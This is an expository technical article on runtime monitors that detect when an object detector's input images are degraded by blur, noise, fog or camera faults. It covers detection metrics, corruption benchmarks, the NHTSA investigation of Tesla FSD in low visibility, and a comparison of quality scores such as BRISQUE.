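# Self-Aware Object Detection: Detecting When a Vision Detector's Input Has Left Its Nominal Operating Regime

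## What a detector does and what a monitor must decide

An object detector is a computer-vision system that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class name such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers build detectors into self-driving cars, drones and landing aids for aircraft, where missing an object can be fatal. Most current detectors are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights fitted to labelled example images rather than from written rules for what a car looks like. As a result, nobody can specify exactly which images a given detector will handle correctly.

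A detector trained on sharp daylight photographs performs the same computation on a blurred or foggy one and returns its output in the same format. If it misses every object, it returns an empty list of boxes, which is also the correct output for an empty road. A runtime monitor runs beside the detector and assesses whether the rest of the system can rely on the detector's input or output. Published monitors differ in what they assess.

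### One image through a detector

Before a detector processes a photograph of a street with several parked cars, software resizes the image. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tests its monitor on detectors that take images 640 pixels a side. One of these is YOLOv10, from a family of fast and widely used networks. Its backbone, a stack of layers at the front of the network, turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers in which each cell summarises one patch of the picture. The grids shrink in steps, from 320 cells a side to 160, 80, 40 and 20. The fine grids respond to edges and texture, and the coarse ones to larger structures such as a wheel or a whole car. The later layers, which predict the boxes around the cars, work only from these grids, so they cannot use any detail the grids lack.

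The later layers turn the grids into candidate boxes. YOLOv10 computes one candidate for every cell at the three coarsest resolutions, for a total of 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates, even if the photograph contains only five cars. Each candidate has four coordinates, a class and a confidence score.

Post-processing then shortens the list. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which discards candidates labelled as background, removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring of several heavily overlapping boxes (non-maximum suppression), and keeps the top *k* of what remains. For COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, *k* is 100. Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, learn to produce one box per object and skip the duplicate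 removal.

Even after this, the list is far too long. ATSS, a common detector that Oksuz and colleagues examined, still returned an average of 86.4 boxes per COCO image, against 7.3 real objects. The last step is therefore to apply a confidence threshold and report only the boxes that score above it. The best threshold, by the error measure they used, was about 0.30 for ATSS and about 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, and each left around six boxes per image. A confidence of 0.5 thus means quite different things in the two detectors. Each confidence score also applies to a single box, and the detector gives no score to the image as a whole. If a car's candidate box scores below the threshold, the report contains no record of it.

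### Scoring the boxes

Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a car measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Most evaluations accept a match at an IoU of 0.5 or higher. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) required 0.7 for a detector that locates runways for landing aircraft. Under that threshold, the shifted box would count as a false detection and the car as a missed object.

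Now suppose the street has four cars and the detector produces five boxes, with confidence scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The boxes at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 each match a different car. The box at 0.70 surrounds a shadow, the box at 0.30 surrounds a dustbin, and the fourth car has no box. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system reports four boxes, three of which are correct. Precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object, is 3/4. Recall, the share of real objects that a reported box matches, is also 3/4. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1 and lowers recall to 1/2.

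Average precision does not require choosing a confidence threshold. We go down the list of detections from most to least confident and record the precision each time a box matches a new car, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The car without a box contributes 0. The mean over the four cars is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all classes, and COCO's version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

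The dustbin did not affect the result because it ranked below the last correct box. Oksuz and colleagues criticise average precision partly because it penalises long tails of low-scoring boxes too little. The more basic problem for a monitor is that precision, recall and mAP all require the true boxes, which a car on the road does not have.

### Nominal conditions, changed appearance and new content

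A good mAP means that a detector works well on images like those in its test set. The *nominal operating regime* is the range of imaging conditions under which engineers trained and validated the detector and expect it to work. An image can differ from the training data in appearance or content, but only a difference in appearance places it outside the nominal operating regime.

In a photograph of a foggy street lined with ordinary cars, the pixels differ from those of the training photographs, but the correct boxes and labels are the same as they would be on a clear day. This is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution *p*(*x*) of images *x* changes while *p*(*y*|*x*), the relation between an image and its correct labels *y*, stays the same. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, trace it to sensor defects and to external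 changes such as snow, fog or nightfall.

Even a sharp, well-lit image can show *semantic novelty*, which is an object that belongs to none of the detector's classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with no class for dogs. The network has no correct label for the dog, so the best a detector can do is draw no box, which doesn't help if the vehicle should brake.

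The two cases call for different responses. Noise removal or a backup sensor may help when a failing camera degrades the image, but neither will add a missing class, such as "dog", to the detector. Familiar objects in unfamiliar forms fall between the two cases. Examples are an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer images. Ferreira and colleagues call this semantic shift and treat it separately from novelty, while Dario and colleagues use the term for both new classes and new forms of known classes.

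Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the correct labels do not, and this definition becomes hard to apply in extreme cases. In dense enough fog, the cars leave no trace in the pixels, so saying that the labels have not changed is more a convention of the test than a fact about the image. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raise the same doubt about whether an over-brightened photograph of a dog should keep its label.

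### Three questions about an image

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by three questions.

A monitor must decide whether the input is within the specified operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). For the runway detector, the specification requires, among other things, clear daylight without fog or rain and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. A monitor can check much of this from satellite positioning and motion sensors, without the image.

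A monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data. An image that does not come from the training distribution is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). One simple check measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge density, and flags images with values that were rare in training.

Will this particular detector fail on it? Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it gives the true answer,

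*D*<sub>*f*</sub> = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) },

where Ω(*x*) stands for the correct output. Everything else is *out of model scope*. The set depends on the model, so two detectors trained on the same photographs have different scopes. For detection someone must also decide when a whole list of boxes is "correct". Dario and colleagues count an image as a failure if it contains a single false box or a single missed object. That is workable with one runway per picture and very strict for a crowded street.

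A few invented cases for the runway detector show how the answers come apart.

| Image | Within the ODD? | Like the training data? | Detector correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear approach, ordinary runway | yes | yes | yes |
| The same approach in thin fog | no | no | yes |
| Clear approach over desert, with no desert airport in training | yes | no | no |
| Clear approach, ordinary runway, box too loose | yes | yes | no |
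| Roll of 15 degrees, with similar images in training | no | yes | yes |

The last row is less odd than it looks. Dario and colleagues compared a public runway dataset with the limits of the approach cone and found that only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images fell inside those limits.

Measurements also show that out-of-distribution inputs and wrong outputs do not always coincide. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs in steps and passed them to an image classifier, which labels the whole picture and draws no boxes. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, then fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from 2 to 4. The classifier therefore got about one in sixteen originals wrong, even though they were in-distribution. At factor 2 it still got four in five pictures right, though a strict monitor would reject them all. The data do not determine the brightness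 factor at which pictures become out-of-distribution. In a further test, the same group simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor, which rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every in-distribution one. Even when the out-of-distribution images showed new classes, the most favorable case for such a monitor, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors because those errors occurred on in-distribution images. It missed a larger share when the out-of-distribution images were altered or deliberately manipulated.

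They conclude that researchers should grade monitors on the errors they catch. That is persuasive where labelled failures exist for testing, but the input question still matters, because an operator may want to know that a lens has fogged over before the detector misses a pedestrian. The two papers also distinguish OOD from out-of-model-scope monitoring differently. For Guérin and colleagues, they are two ways of testing the same monitor. Dario and colleagues also classify monitors by the signal they use. They count any monitor that reads the model's internal features or outputs as out-of-model-scope, because an odd feature may stem from the image or from the model's handling of it. By that rule, the monitor of Becker and colleagues is out-of-model-scope because it reads the backbone's feature maps, even though its purpose is to assess the input.

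### Two meanings of "self-aware"

The term "self-aware object detection" is split in the same way. Oksuz and colleagues use it for a detector that remains robust under changed conditions, gives confidence scores that match its actual accuracy (calibration), and can reject an image outright. Becker and colleagues use it for the ability to assess whether the input is still within the nominal operating regime. They state that their score warns of changed imaging conditions and is not a calibrated predictor of failure.

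The 2023 test rules and the 2026 experiments conflict on how to treat a mildly blurred photograph. Under the 2023 rules, a detector loses marks for rejecting images at severity 1 or 3, on a scale of synthetic degradation that runs to 5. In the 2026 experiments, an image at severity 1 counts as degraded, so the monitor should give it a high score. The same monitor could therefore do very well by one standard and badly by the other.

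### From a score to error rates

Most monitors reduce an image to a single *monitor score*, where a higher score means the image is further from nominal. The monitor flags the image if its score is above a threshold and accepts it otherwise. Becker and colleagues set the threshold so that only a chosen share of clean images exceeds it, which requires no examples of bad images.

The monitor's *false alarm rate* is the fraction of acceptable images that it flags. Its *miss rate* is the number of images it wrongly lets through divided by the number it should have flagged. The miss rate does not count objects that the detector misses within an image.

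Suppose three clean images score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three degraded images score 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.25 catches every degraded image but raises one false alarm, so the miss rate is 0 and the false alarm rate is 1/3. Raising the threshold to 0.50 removes the false alarm but misses the degraded image that scored 0.30, so the miss rate becomes 1/3 and the false alarm rate 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn degraded image scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, and 50% is chance. Here there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The degraded image at 0.30 scores higher than two of the clean images but lower than the one at 0.40, while those at 0.60 and 0.80 score higher than all three. The degraded image therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 of the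 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 89%. (A tie would count as half.) AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing 0.80 with 80 would not change it.

The result also depends on which images the evaluator counts as positive. Suppose the detector failed on the degraded images scored 0.60 and 0.80 and on the clean image scored 0.20, but succeeded on the other three. If the evaluator counts failures as positive, the comparison is between 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80 and the remaining scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40, which gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 wins out of 9. The same monitor therefore scores 89% as a detector of degradation and 78% as a predictor of failure.

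## Why degraded images make detectors fail silently

A detector's backbone computes mostly with small filters. Each filter slides over the image, multiplies the pixels beneath it by fixed weights and adds up the results. These sums form a feature map. Training fits the weights to the photographs in the training set. Blur, noise, compression, fog and low resolution each change the sums differently.

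### From pixels to feature maps

In a row of pixels that crosses the edge of a car, the road might have brightness 0 and the bodywork 100. The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it returns 100 at the edge and 0 everywhere else. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. If it averages over five pixels, the jump becomes a ramp that climbs 20 per step, and the filter returns 20 in five places instead of 100 in one. The next layers, which learned from strong, narrow edges, receive weak, wide ones.

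Noise creates false edges. If the brightness of each pixel varies at random with a standard deviation of 40, the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of √2 × 40 ≈ 57, even on bare tarmac. The real edge of 100 is then less than twice the size of a typical random difference.

JPEG compression both removes edges and adds them. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Strong compression rounds most of the fine patterns to zero. Texture inside a block disappears, and neighbouring blocks no longer match at their borders, which leaves a faint grid of edges that was not in the scene.

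Low resolution discards fine detail. Software can enlarge a small image to 640 pixels a side before it reaches the detector, but this only interpolates between the remaining pixels.

Fog reduces contrast, and the reduction depends on distance. In the standard model, the camera records the brightness

*I* = *J* *t* + *A* (1 − *t*), with *t* = e<sup>−*βd*</sup>,

where *J* is the brightness of the object in clear air, *A* the brightness of the fog, *d* the distance in metres and *β* the density of the fog. The difference in brightness between a car and the road beside it shrinks by the factor *t*. At *β* = 0.02, *t* is 0.67 at 20 metres and 0.14 at 100 metres, so a nearby car keeps two-thirds of its contrast and a distant one about a seventh.

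### Why small objects go first

Fog affects distant objects most, and these appear small in the image. The other degradations also affect small objects most, but not because of distance. For example, if blur averages over squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a bright object of 30 by 30 pixels keeps its full brightness in the middle. An object of 3 by 3 pixels fills at most 9 of the 81 pixels in any average, so its contrast falls to a ninth of its original value.

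A network can counter random noise by combining evidence from many pixels, and a large object covers more pixels. Suppose an object is 10 grey levels brighter than the road and the noise has a standard deviation of 40. Averaging over 20 by 20 pixels cuts the noise to 40/√400 = 2, well below the 10-level difference. Averaging over 4 by 4 pixels cuts it only to 40/√16 = 10, which is as large as the difference, so the object can no longer be distinguished from random variation.

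Because its feature maps are coarse, the detector has little spare information about small objects when an image is degraded. In the finest grid from which YOLOv10 predicts boxes, each cell is 8 pixels wide. A car 160 pixels wide spans about twenty cells, and the detector may still recognise it from half of them. A pedestrian 12 pixels wide spans only two or three cells.

### The standard corruption suite

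In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a set of synthetic corruptions for testing image classifiers. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted it to detectors. It has 15 types in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG

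Each type comes in five severities, so every test photograph yields 75 altered copies. The suite is meant to measure how a detector performs on corruptions absent from its training data, so developers are not supposed to train on any of them. Four further types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) were reserved for tuning a model before the final test, though the 2026 experiments use all nineteen types for testing.

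If *P*<sub>*c*,*s*</sub> is the detector's accuracy under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the mean performance under corruption is

mPC = (1/15) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (1/5) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*<sub>*c*,*s*</sub>,

and the relative performance under corruption is rPC = mPC / *P*<sub>clean</sub>. An rPC of 50% means that the detector loses half its accuracy on average over the 75 conditions. The original results for Faster R-CNN with a standard backbone (ResNet-50) were as follows.

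| Test set | Clean accuracy | Mean under corruption | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (simple photographs) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which fits the account above. Small objects cannot explain the whole gap, because the PASCAL figures use only the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, while the other two average over stricter ones.

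They also tried to find where in the network the loss occurs. On COCO, a larger backbone raised relative performance from 50.2% to 56.6%. More elaborate layers after the backbone improved accuracy on clean images but left relative performance at about 50%. They interpret this to mean that later layers cannot recover information that the backbone's encoding has lost. The strongest detector they tested, Hybrid Task Cascade, had a relative performance of 64.7%, but it combined a better backbone with extra training data, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

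Changing the training data did not remove the problem either. Adding copies of the COCO training photographs repainted with the textures of random paintings, which pushes a network to rely on shape, raised relative performance to 58.9%, but the detector still lost about two-fifths of its accuracy.

On a version of Cityscapes with realistic synthetic fog, accuracy fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as *β* rose from 0.005 to 0.01 and 0.02. In real weather, a detector trained on clear-weather driving images scored 27.8 on clear images, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. The rain result is weak evidence of robustness, because many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. In a separate test, a detector trained on daytime images dropped from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night.

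### Severity is not a unit of measurement

The amount a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms a detector. On PASCAL, Michaelis and colleagues found that corruption types that changed the pixels more tended to leave more accuracy intact, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness shift nearly every pixel but preserve the local differences that filters respond to. Impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, which changes the image little on average but strongly affects the filters' output.

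The severity numbers are not a common scale across types of degradation either. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how strong each level of the suite is on COCO images. One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic comparison of pixels in which a lower value means more distortion. Gaussian noise at severity 1 has a PSNR of 22.3 decibels, and JPEG compression at severity 5 has 24.4. By this measure the mildest noise is stronger than the heaviest compression, although LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network's features, ranks them the other way round.

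Within a single type of degradation, a higher severity level is not always stronger. The elastic transform, which warps the picture, has a PSNR of 12.8 at severity 2 and 18.7 at severity 3, so severity 3 is the weaker of the two. The transform also warps the objects without moving their hand-drawn boxes, so a detector that correctly follows a warped outline can lose points for it.

### Newer detectors

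Detectors have become more accurate on clean images over the past seven years, but they still lose accuracy on degraded ones. Becker and colleagues tested three generations of YOLO (v9, v10 and v11) and RT-DETR, which has a different, transformer-based architecture, on COCO images with mixed corruptions. All four models lost mAP steadily as severity increased, and their curves had similar shapes. YOLOv10's loss varied widely between corruption types.

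In the taxonomy paper, the same group compared the standard suite with 24 distortions from research on how people judge image quality. At equal nominal severity, the standard suite usually did more damage to YOLOv10. Its designers wanted to stress recognition systems, while the image-quality distortions cover changes that a viewer can notice, and these changes often leave object shapes intact.

Other recent tests agree that noise and strong blur are among the most damaging degradations. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) found that YOLO models trained on COCO were most robust to changes in brightness and mild blur, and less robust to noise and strong blur, which destroy local detail. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance footage, reports that the mAP of DETR, an earlier transformer detector, fell below about 10% under Gaussian noise or motion blur at severity 5. Its successor,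 Deformable-DETR, did better but still lost about two-thirds of its mAP under noise, motion blur or snow at the same severity.

### Why nothing looks wrong

In operation, without labelled images, the detector's output gives little sign of these losses.

In the YOLO family, the detector's last layer adds up the evidence for each candidate box into a number *z* and converts it to a confidence score, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Nearly all of the thousands of candidates in a training image cover background, so training drives the score towards 0 wherever an object's features are absent. When blur or fog removes a car's features, *z* falls. A drop from 2 to −1, for example, takes the score from 0.88 to 0.27. The car's box then scores like a piece of road, and the detector has no separate output to mark the patch as unreadable.

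The confidence threshold then discards the evidence that something has changed. Suppose a street contains ten cars, ordered from nearest to farthest, and the system reports only boxes that score above 0.5. The scores below are invented.

| Car | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
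| Degraded image | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In the clear image, the system reports all ten cars with a mean confidence of 0.77. In the degraded image, it reports three, with a mean confidence of (0.86 + 0.80 + 0.64)/3 = 0.77. Recall falls from 100% to 30%, but the mean confidence of the reported cars stays the same. The mean over all ten cars falls from 0.77 to 0.39, but the system cannot compute it because it has no way to identify the cars among its thousands of low-scoring candidates.

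If the degradation worsens slightly and the third car also drops below 0.5, the mean confidence of the reported boxes rises to 0.83. A monitor tracking this mean would show an improvement just as the detector lost another car. Once no boxes remain, the mean is undefined and the output is the same as for an empty road. The number of boxes does fall, from ten to three, but a quiet street with three cars also produces three boxes.

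The example also shows a limit of the accuracy figures above. Becker and colleagues computed mAP with a confidence threshold of 0.001 so that all detectors faced the same filtering. At that threshold, all ten cars in the degraded image still count as detections. If no false box scores higher than any of them, average precision is still 100%, but a system that reports only boxes above 0.5 misses seven of the cars. A modest drop in mAP can therefore accompany a large drop in recall in deployment. Lowering the 0.5 threshold would recover some of the cars, but the best threshold changes as images degrade.

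### Camera faults

Like weather, blur and noise, failures in the camera or the electronics behind it can ruin an image, and the results often differ from anything in the standard suite.

Dirt on the lens hides part of the scene and leaves the rest sharp. A spot that covers 5% of the picture barely affects an average taken over the whole image, yet it can hide a pedestrian completely. Condensation lowers contrast as fog does, but because it sits on the glass, it affects near and far objects alike. A single dead pixel is usually harmless, but a dead row or column draws a line across the image, and edge filters respond to it along its entire length.

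Failed exposure destroys information before any software runs. An 8-bit camera records brightness from 0 to 255. If the exposure is 50% too high, two surfaces that should read 200 and 240 would need values of 300 and 360, so the camera records 255 for both. Darkening the image afterwards cannot restore the boundary between them.

Becker and colleagues include 16 such camera and system failures in their 2026 benchmark and sort degradations by whether they arise in the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, or data transfer. They find that camera and system failures can be abrupt, whereas the standard suite mostly lowers accuracy gradually. An abrupt failure is not preceded by slightly worse images that could trigger an early warning. A frozen video feed is even harder to detect because it supplies a sharp picture of a past scene, and a monitor that judges one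 frame at a time cannot tell that the picture is out of date.

### A field case: Tesla and reduced visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone. Its "degradation detection" function is meant to warn the driver when fog, glare or dust impairs the cameras, which makes the function a monitor in the sense used here. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the investigation initially also covered three Model 3 crashes.

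NHTSA later upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents. According to the agency's report, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility", or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In these crashes, the system failed both to track the vehicle and to warn the driver in time. Tesla updated the function after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

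On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported this in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing the American site Electrek. The requests cover, among other things, a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pursues a recall.

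The case gives good reason to think that a monitor in a production car can miss ordinary glare and fog. It can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the files cover crashes and nobody has published how often the function warned drivers correctly in similar conditions. There may also have been more than nine incidents, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

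### How the 2026 comparison on COCO works

To measure a miss rate, researchers need to know which images are degraded, and the simplest way to know is to degrade them on purpose. Becker and colleagues do this to compare their monitor with many others.

They use the 5,000 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set as the clean images and corrupt a copy of each, cycling through corruption types such as Gaussian noise from one photograph to the next. Each photograph keeps its type at all five severities, so differences in results between severities do not come from a different mix of corruptions. Every monitor scores the clean and corrupted images, and the group computes one AUROC per monitor at each severity, with corrupted images as the positives. Each AUROC covers 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million pairs of one clean and one corrupted image.

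The clean and degraded images show the same scenes, so recognising unusual content doesn't help a monitor tell them apart. The clean images also come from the same collection as the detectors' training photographs, so false alarms are less likely than they would be with a new camera in a new place.

A monitor can have a high AUROC on mixed corruptions even if it can't detect one of them. Each type is compared with the same clean images, so the mixed AUROC is the average of the per-type AUROCs, weighted by each type's share of the corrupted images. With ten equally common types, a monitor that separated nine perfectly from clean images and was at chance on the tenth would score (9 × 100 + 50)/10 = 95%.

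The group's own monitor also trains on synthetic degradations, some of which are of the same types as those in the test. In the main set-up, its training images come from the image-quality distortions, while the test uses the standard suite. Both include motion blur, impulse noise, JPEG compression and pixelation, in different implementations and strengths. A high score on blurred images therefore shows that the monitor can detect a new version of a familiar degradation. Fog, frost and snow occur only in the test, so they are a stricter test of whether it can detect degradations it never trained on.

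## Measuring the quality of the image itself

Some monitors use only the image's pixels, so an engineer can attach one to any detector and keep it when the detector changes. Most of the methods come from *image quality assessment*, which tries to predict how good an image looks to people and is used in areas such as video streaming. Full-reference methods compare a distorted image with its original. A camera on a moving car has no original for comparison, so a monitor needs a *no-reference* method, which uses only the image itself.

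### BRISQUE, step by step

BRISQUE (Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator) is a widely used no-reference method that Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012) introduced in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*. It relies on the fact that, after a simple normalisation, the pixel values of most undistorted photographs follow nearly the same bell curve, whatever the photographs show, and distortion changes the shape of that curve.

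The normalisation subtracts the local mean from each pixel and divides by the local contrast:

*Î* = (*I* − *μ*) / (*σ* + 1),

where *I* is the pixel's brightness, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the 7 by 7 pixels around it, with more weight on the nearer ones. The 1 keeps the result stable in flat areas, where *σ* is close to zero. Take a pixel on rough bark that is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, with *σ* = 19. Its normalised value is 20/20 = 1. A pixel in a nearly even sky, 2 levels brighter than its surroundings with *σ* = 1, also gets 2/2 = 1. Bark and sky end up on the same scale, which removes much of the difference between one scene and another.

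BRISQUE then fits a curve to the histogram of all the normalised values. The height of the curve at *x* is proportional to exp(−(|*x*|/*b*)<sup>*α*</sup>), where *b* sets the width and *α* the shape. An *α* of 2 gives the normal bell curve, and an *α* of 1 gives a Laplacian curve, with a sharper peak and longer tails. Blur makes the histogram more Laplacian, because most pixels are close to their local mean while a few edges still stand out. White noise makes the tails thinner.

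The histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so BRISQUE also multiplies each normalised value by that of its neighbour, in four directions. Blur makes neighbours alike, so the products are mostly positive (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). With strong noise, neighbours are nearly unrelated, and a product of −0.56 is about as likely as one of +0.56. For each direction, BRISQUE fits an asymmetric curve with four parameters to the products, which gives 16 parameters in all, according to *Advanced Image Quality Assessment for Hand- and Fingervein Biometrics* (2023). Adding the two from the first curve makes 18. BRISQUE computes these at full and at reduced resolution, for a total of 36.

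The last step turns the 36 numbers into one score. According to *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic* (2026), a regression model trained on human quality ratings produces this score, and a higher score means a worse picture. BRISQUE therefore compares an image with natural images only indirectly, although people often describe it as such a comparison. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, contrast BRISQUE with a later method from Mittal's group that compares an image's statistics directly with those of a reference set, without using human judgement.

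Dividing by local contrast partly hides degradation that is itself a loss of contrast. In the fog model of the previous section, with *β* = 0.02, contrast at 100 metres falls to about a seventh. For the bark pixel, both the numerator and *σ* shrink by that factor, so the normalised value only drops from 1 to 0.76. At 20 metres it is still 0.98. BRISQUE should therefore respond less to fog than to blur or noise. However, fog does not weaken camera noise, so fogged areas would look grainier after normalisation. The COCO results for BRISQUE mix all corruption types, so they don't show how much this matters.

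### Entropy and high-frequency power

Becker and colleagues also tried two simpler cues. One is the entropy of the grey levels,

*H* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of pixels with grey level *k*. The other uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns from coarse to fine. If |*F*(*f*)|² is the power at frequency *f*, the share of power in fine detail is

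*R* = Σ<sub>*f* > *f*₀</sub> |*F*(*f*)|² / Σ<sub>*f* > 0</sub> |*F*(*f*)|²,

for some cut-off *f*₀. Becker and colleagues combine high-frequency power with the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by power. Both cues need clean COCO training images to establish what is normal, since a departure in either direction can indicate trouble. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it.

For example, a row of pixels that repeats the values 160, 120, 80, 40 contains a coarse wave that repeats every four pixels and a fine one that repeats every two. The Fourier transform of one period gives a power of 25,600 for the coarse wave and (160 − 120 + 80 − 40)² = 6,400 for the fine one, so *R* = 6,400/32,000 = 20%. Averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour blurs the row, and the values become 140, 100, 60, 100. The coarse wave keeps half its power, but the fine wave's power falls to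 (140 − 100 + 60 − 100)² = 0, so *R* is also zero.

Blur lowers the entropy of the same row from 2 bits, for four equally common grey levels, to 1.5. But in a row that repeats 0, 0, 100, 100, the same blur produces 0, 50, 100, 50 and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1.5. The direction of the change therefore can't be predicted in advance, and a monitor may detect no change in a picture that contains both patterns.

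*R* changes in a more predictable direction, but it also varies with the scene. A blurred brick wall may contain as much fine detail as a sharp photograph of a cloudy sky. Mittal and colleagues note that the power in natural images falls off roughly as 1/*f*<sup>*γ*</sup>, with an exponent *γ* that varies over a small range. Mild degradation has to stand out from that variation to be detected.

### Learned quality scores

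Newer methods replace the hand-made statistics with deep networks. The three described here all aim to agree with human opinion, but only MANIQA, a transformer, learns directly from human ratings of images. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, to measure whether an image matches a phrase such as "good photo" better than "bad photo". QualiCLIP retrains CLIP on progressively degraded copies of images, so that the match with the favourable phrase weakens as the degradation grows. The QualiCLIP paper calls the method "opinion-unaware" because its training uses no human ratings.

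Becker and colleagues applied all of these methods to the mixed-corruption COCO test without adapting the learned networks to it. The AUROC figures below are in per cent.

| Monitor score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 74.7 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| Frequency statistics | 56.6 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| Entropy | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 58.9 | 59.7 |
| CLIP-IQA | 57.8 | 60.4 | 62.3 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
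| QualiCLIP | 53.2 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| MANIQA | 52.9 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

At severity 1, the learned scores are close to chance, while BRISQUE gives the degraded image the higher score in three pairs out of four. BRISQUE needs no data from the detector, yet through severity 3 it beats every monitor in the paper that measures a generic distance between detector features. The best of these reaches 65.9% at severity 1. At severities 4 and 5, two of them overtake BRISQUE, with up to 86.2% against its 82.5%. The paper's own monitor, which learns from degraded images, is well ahead of BRISQUE at every severity.

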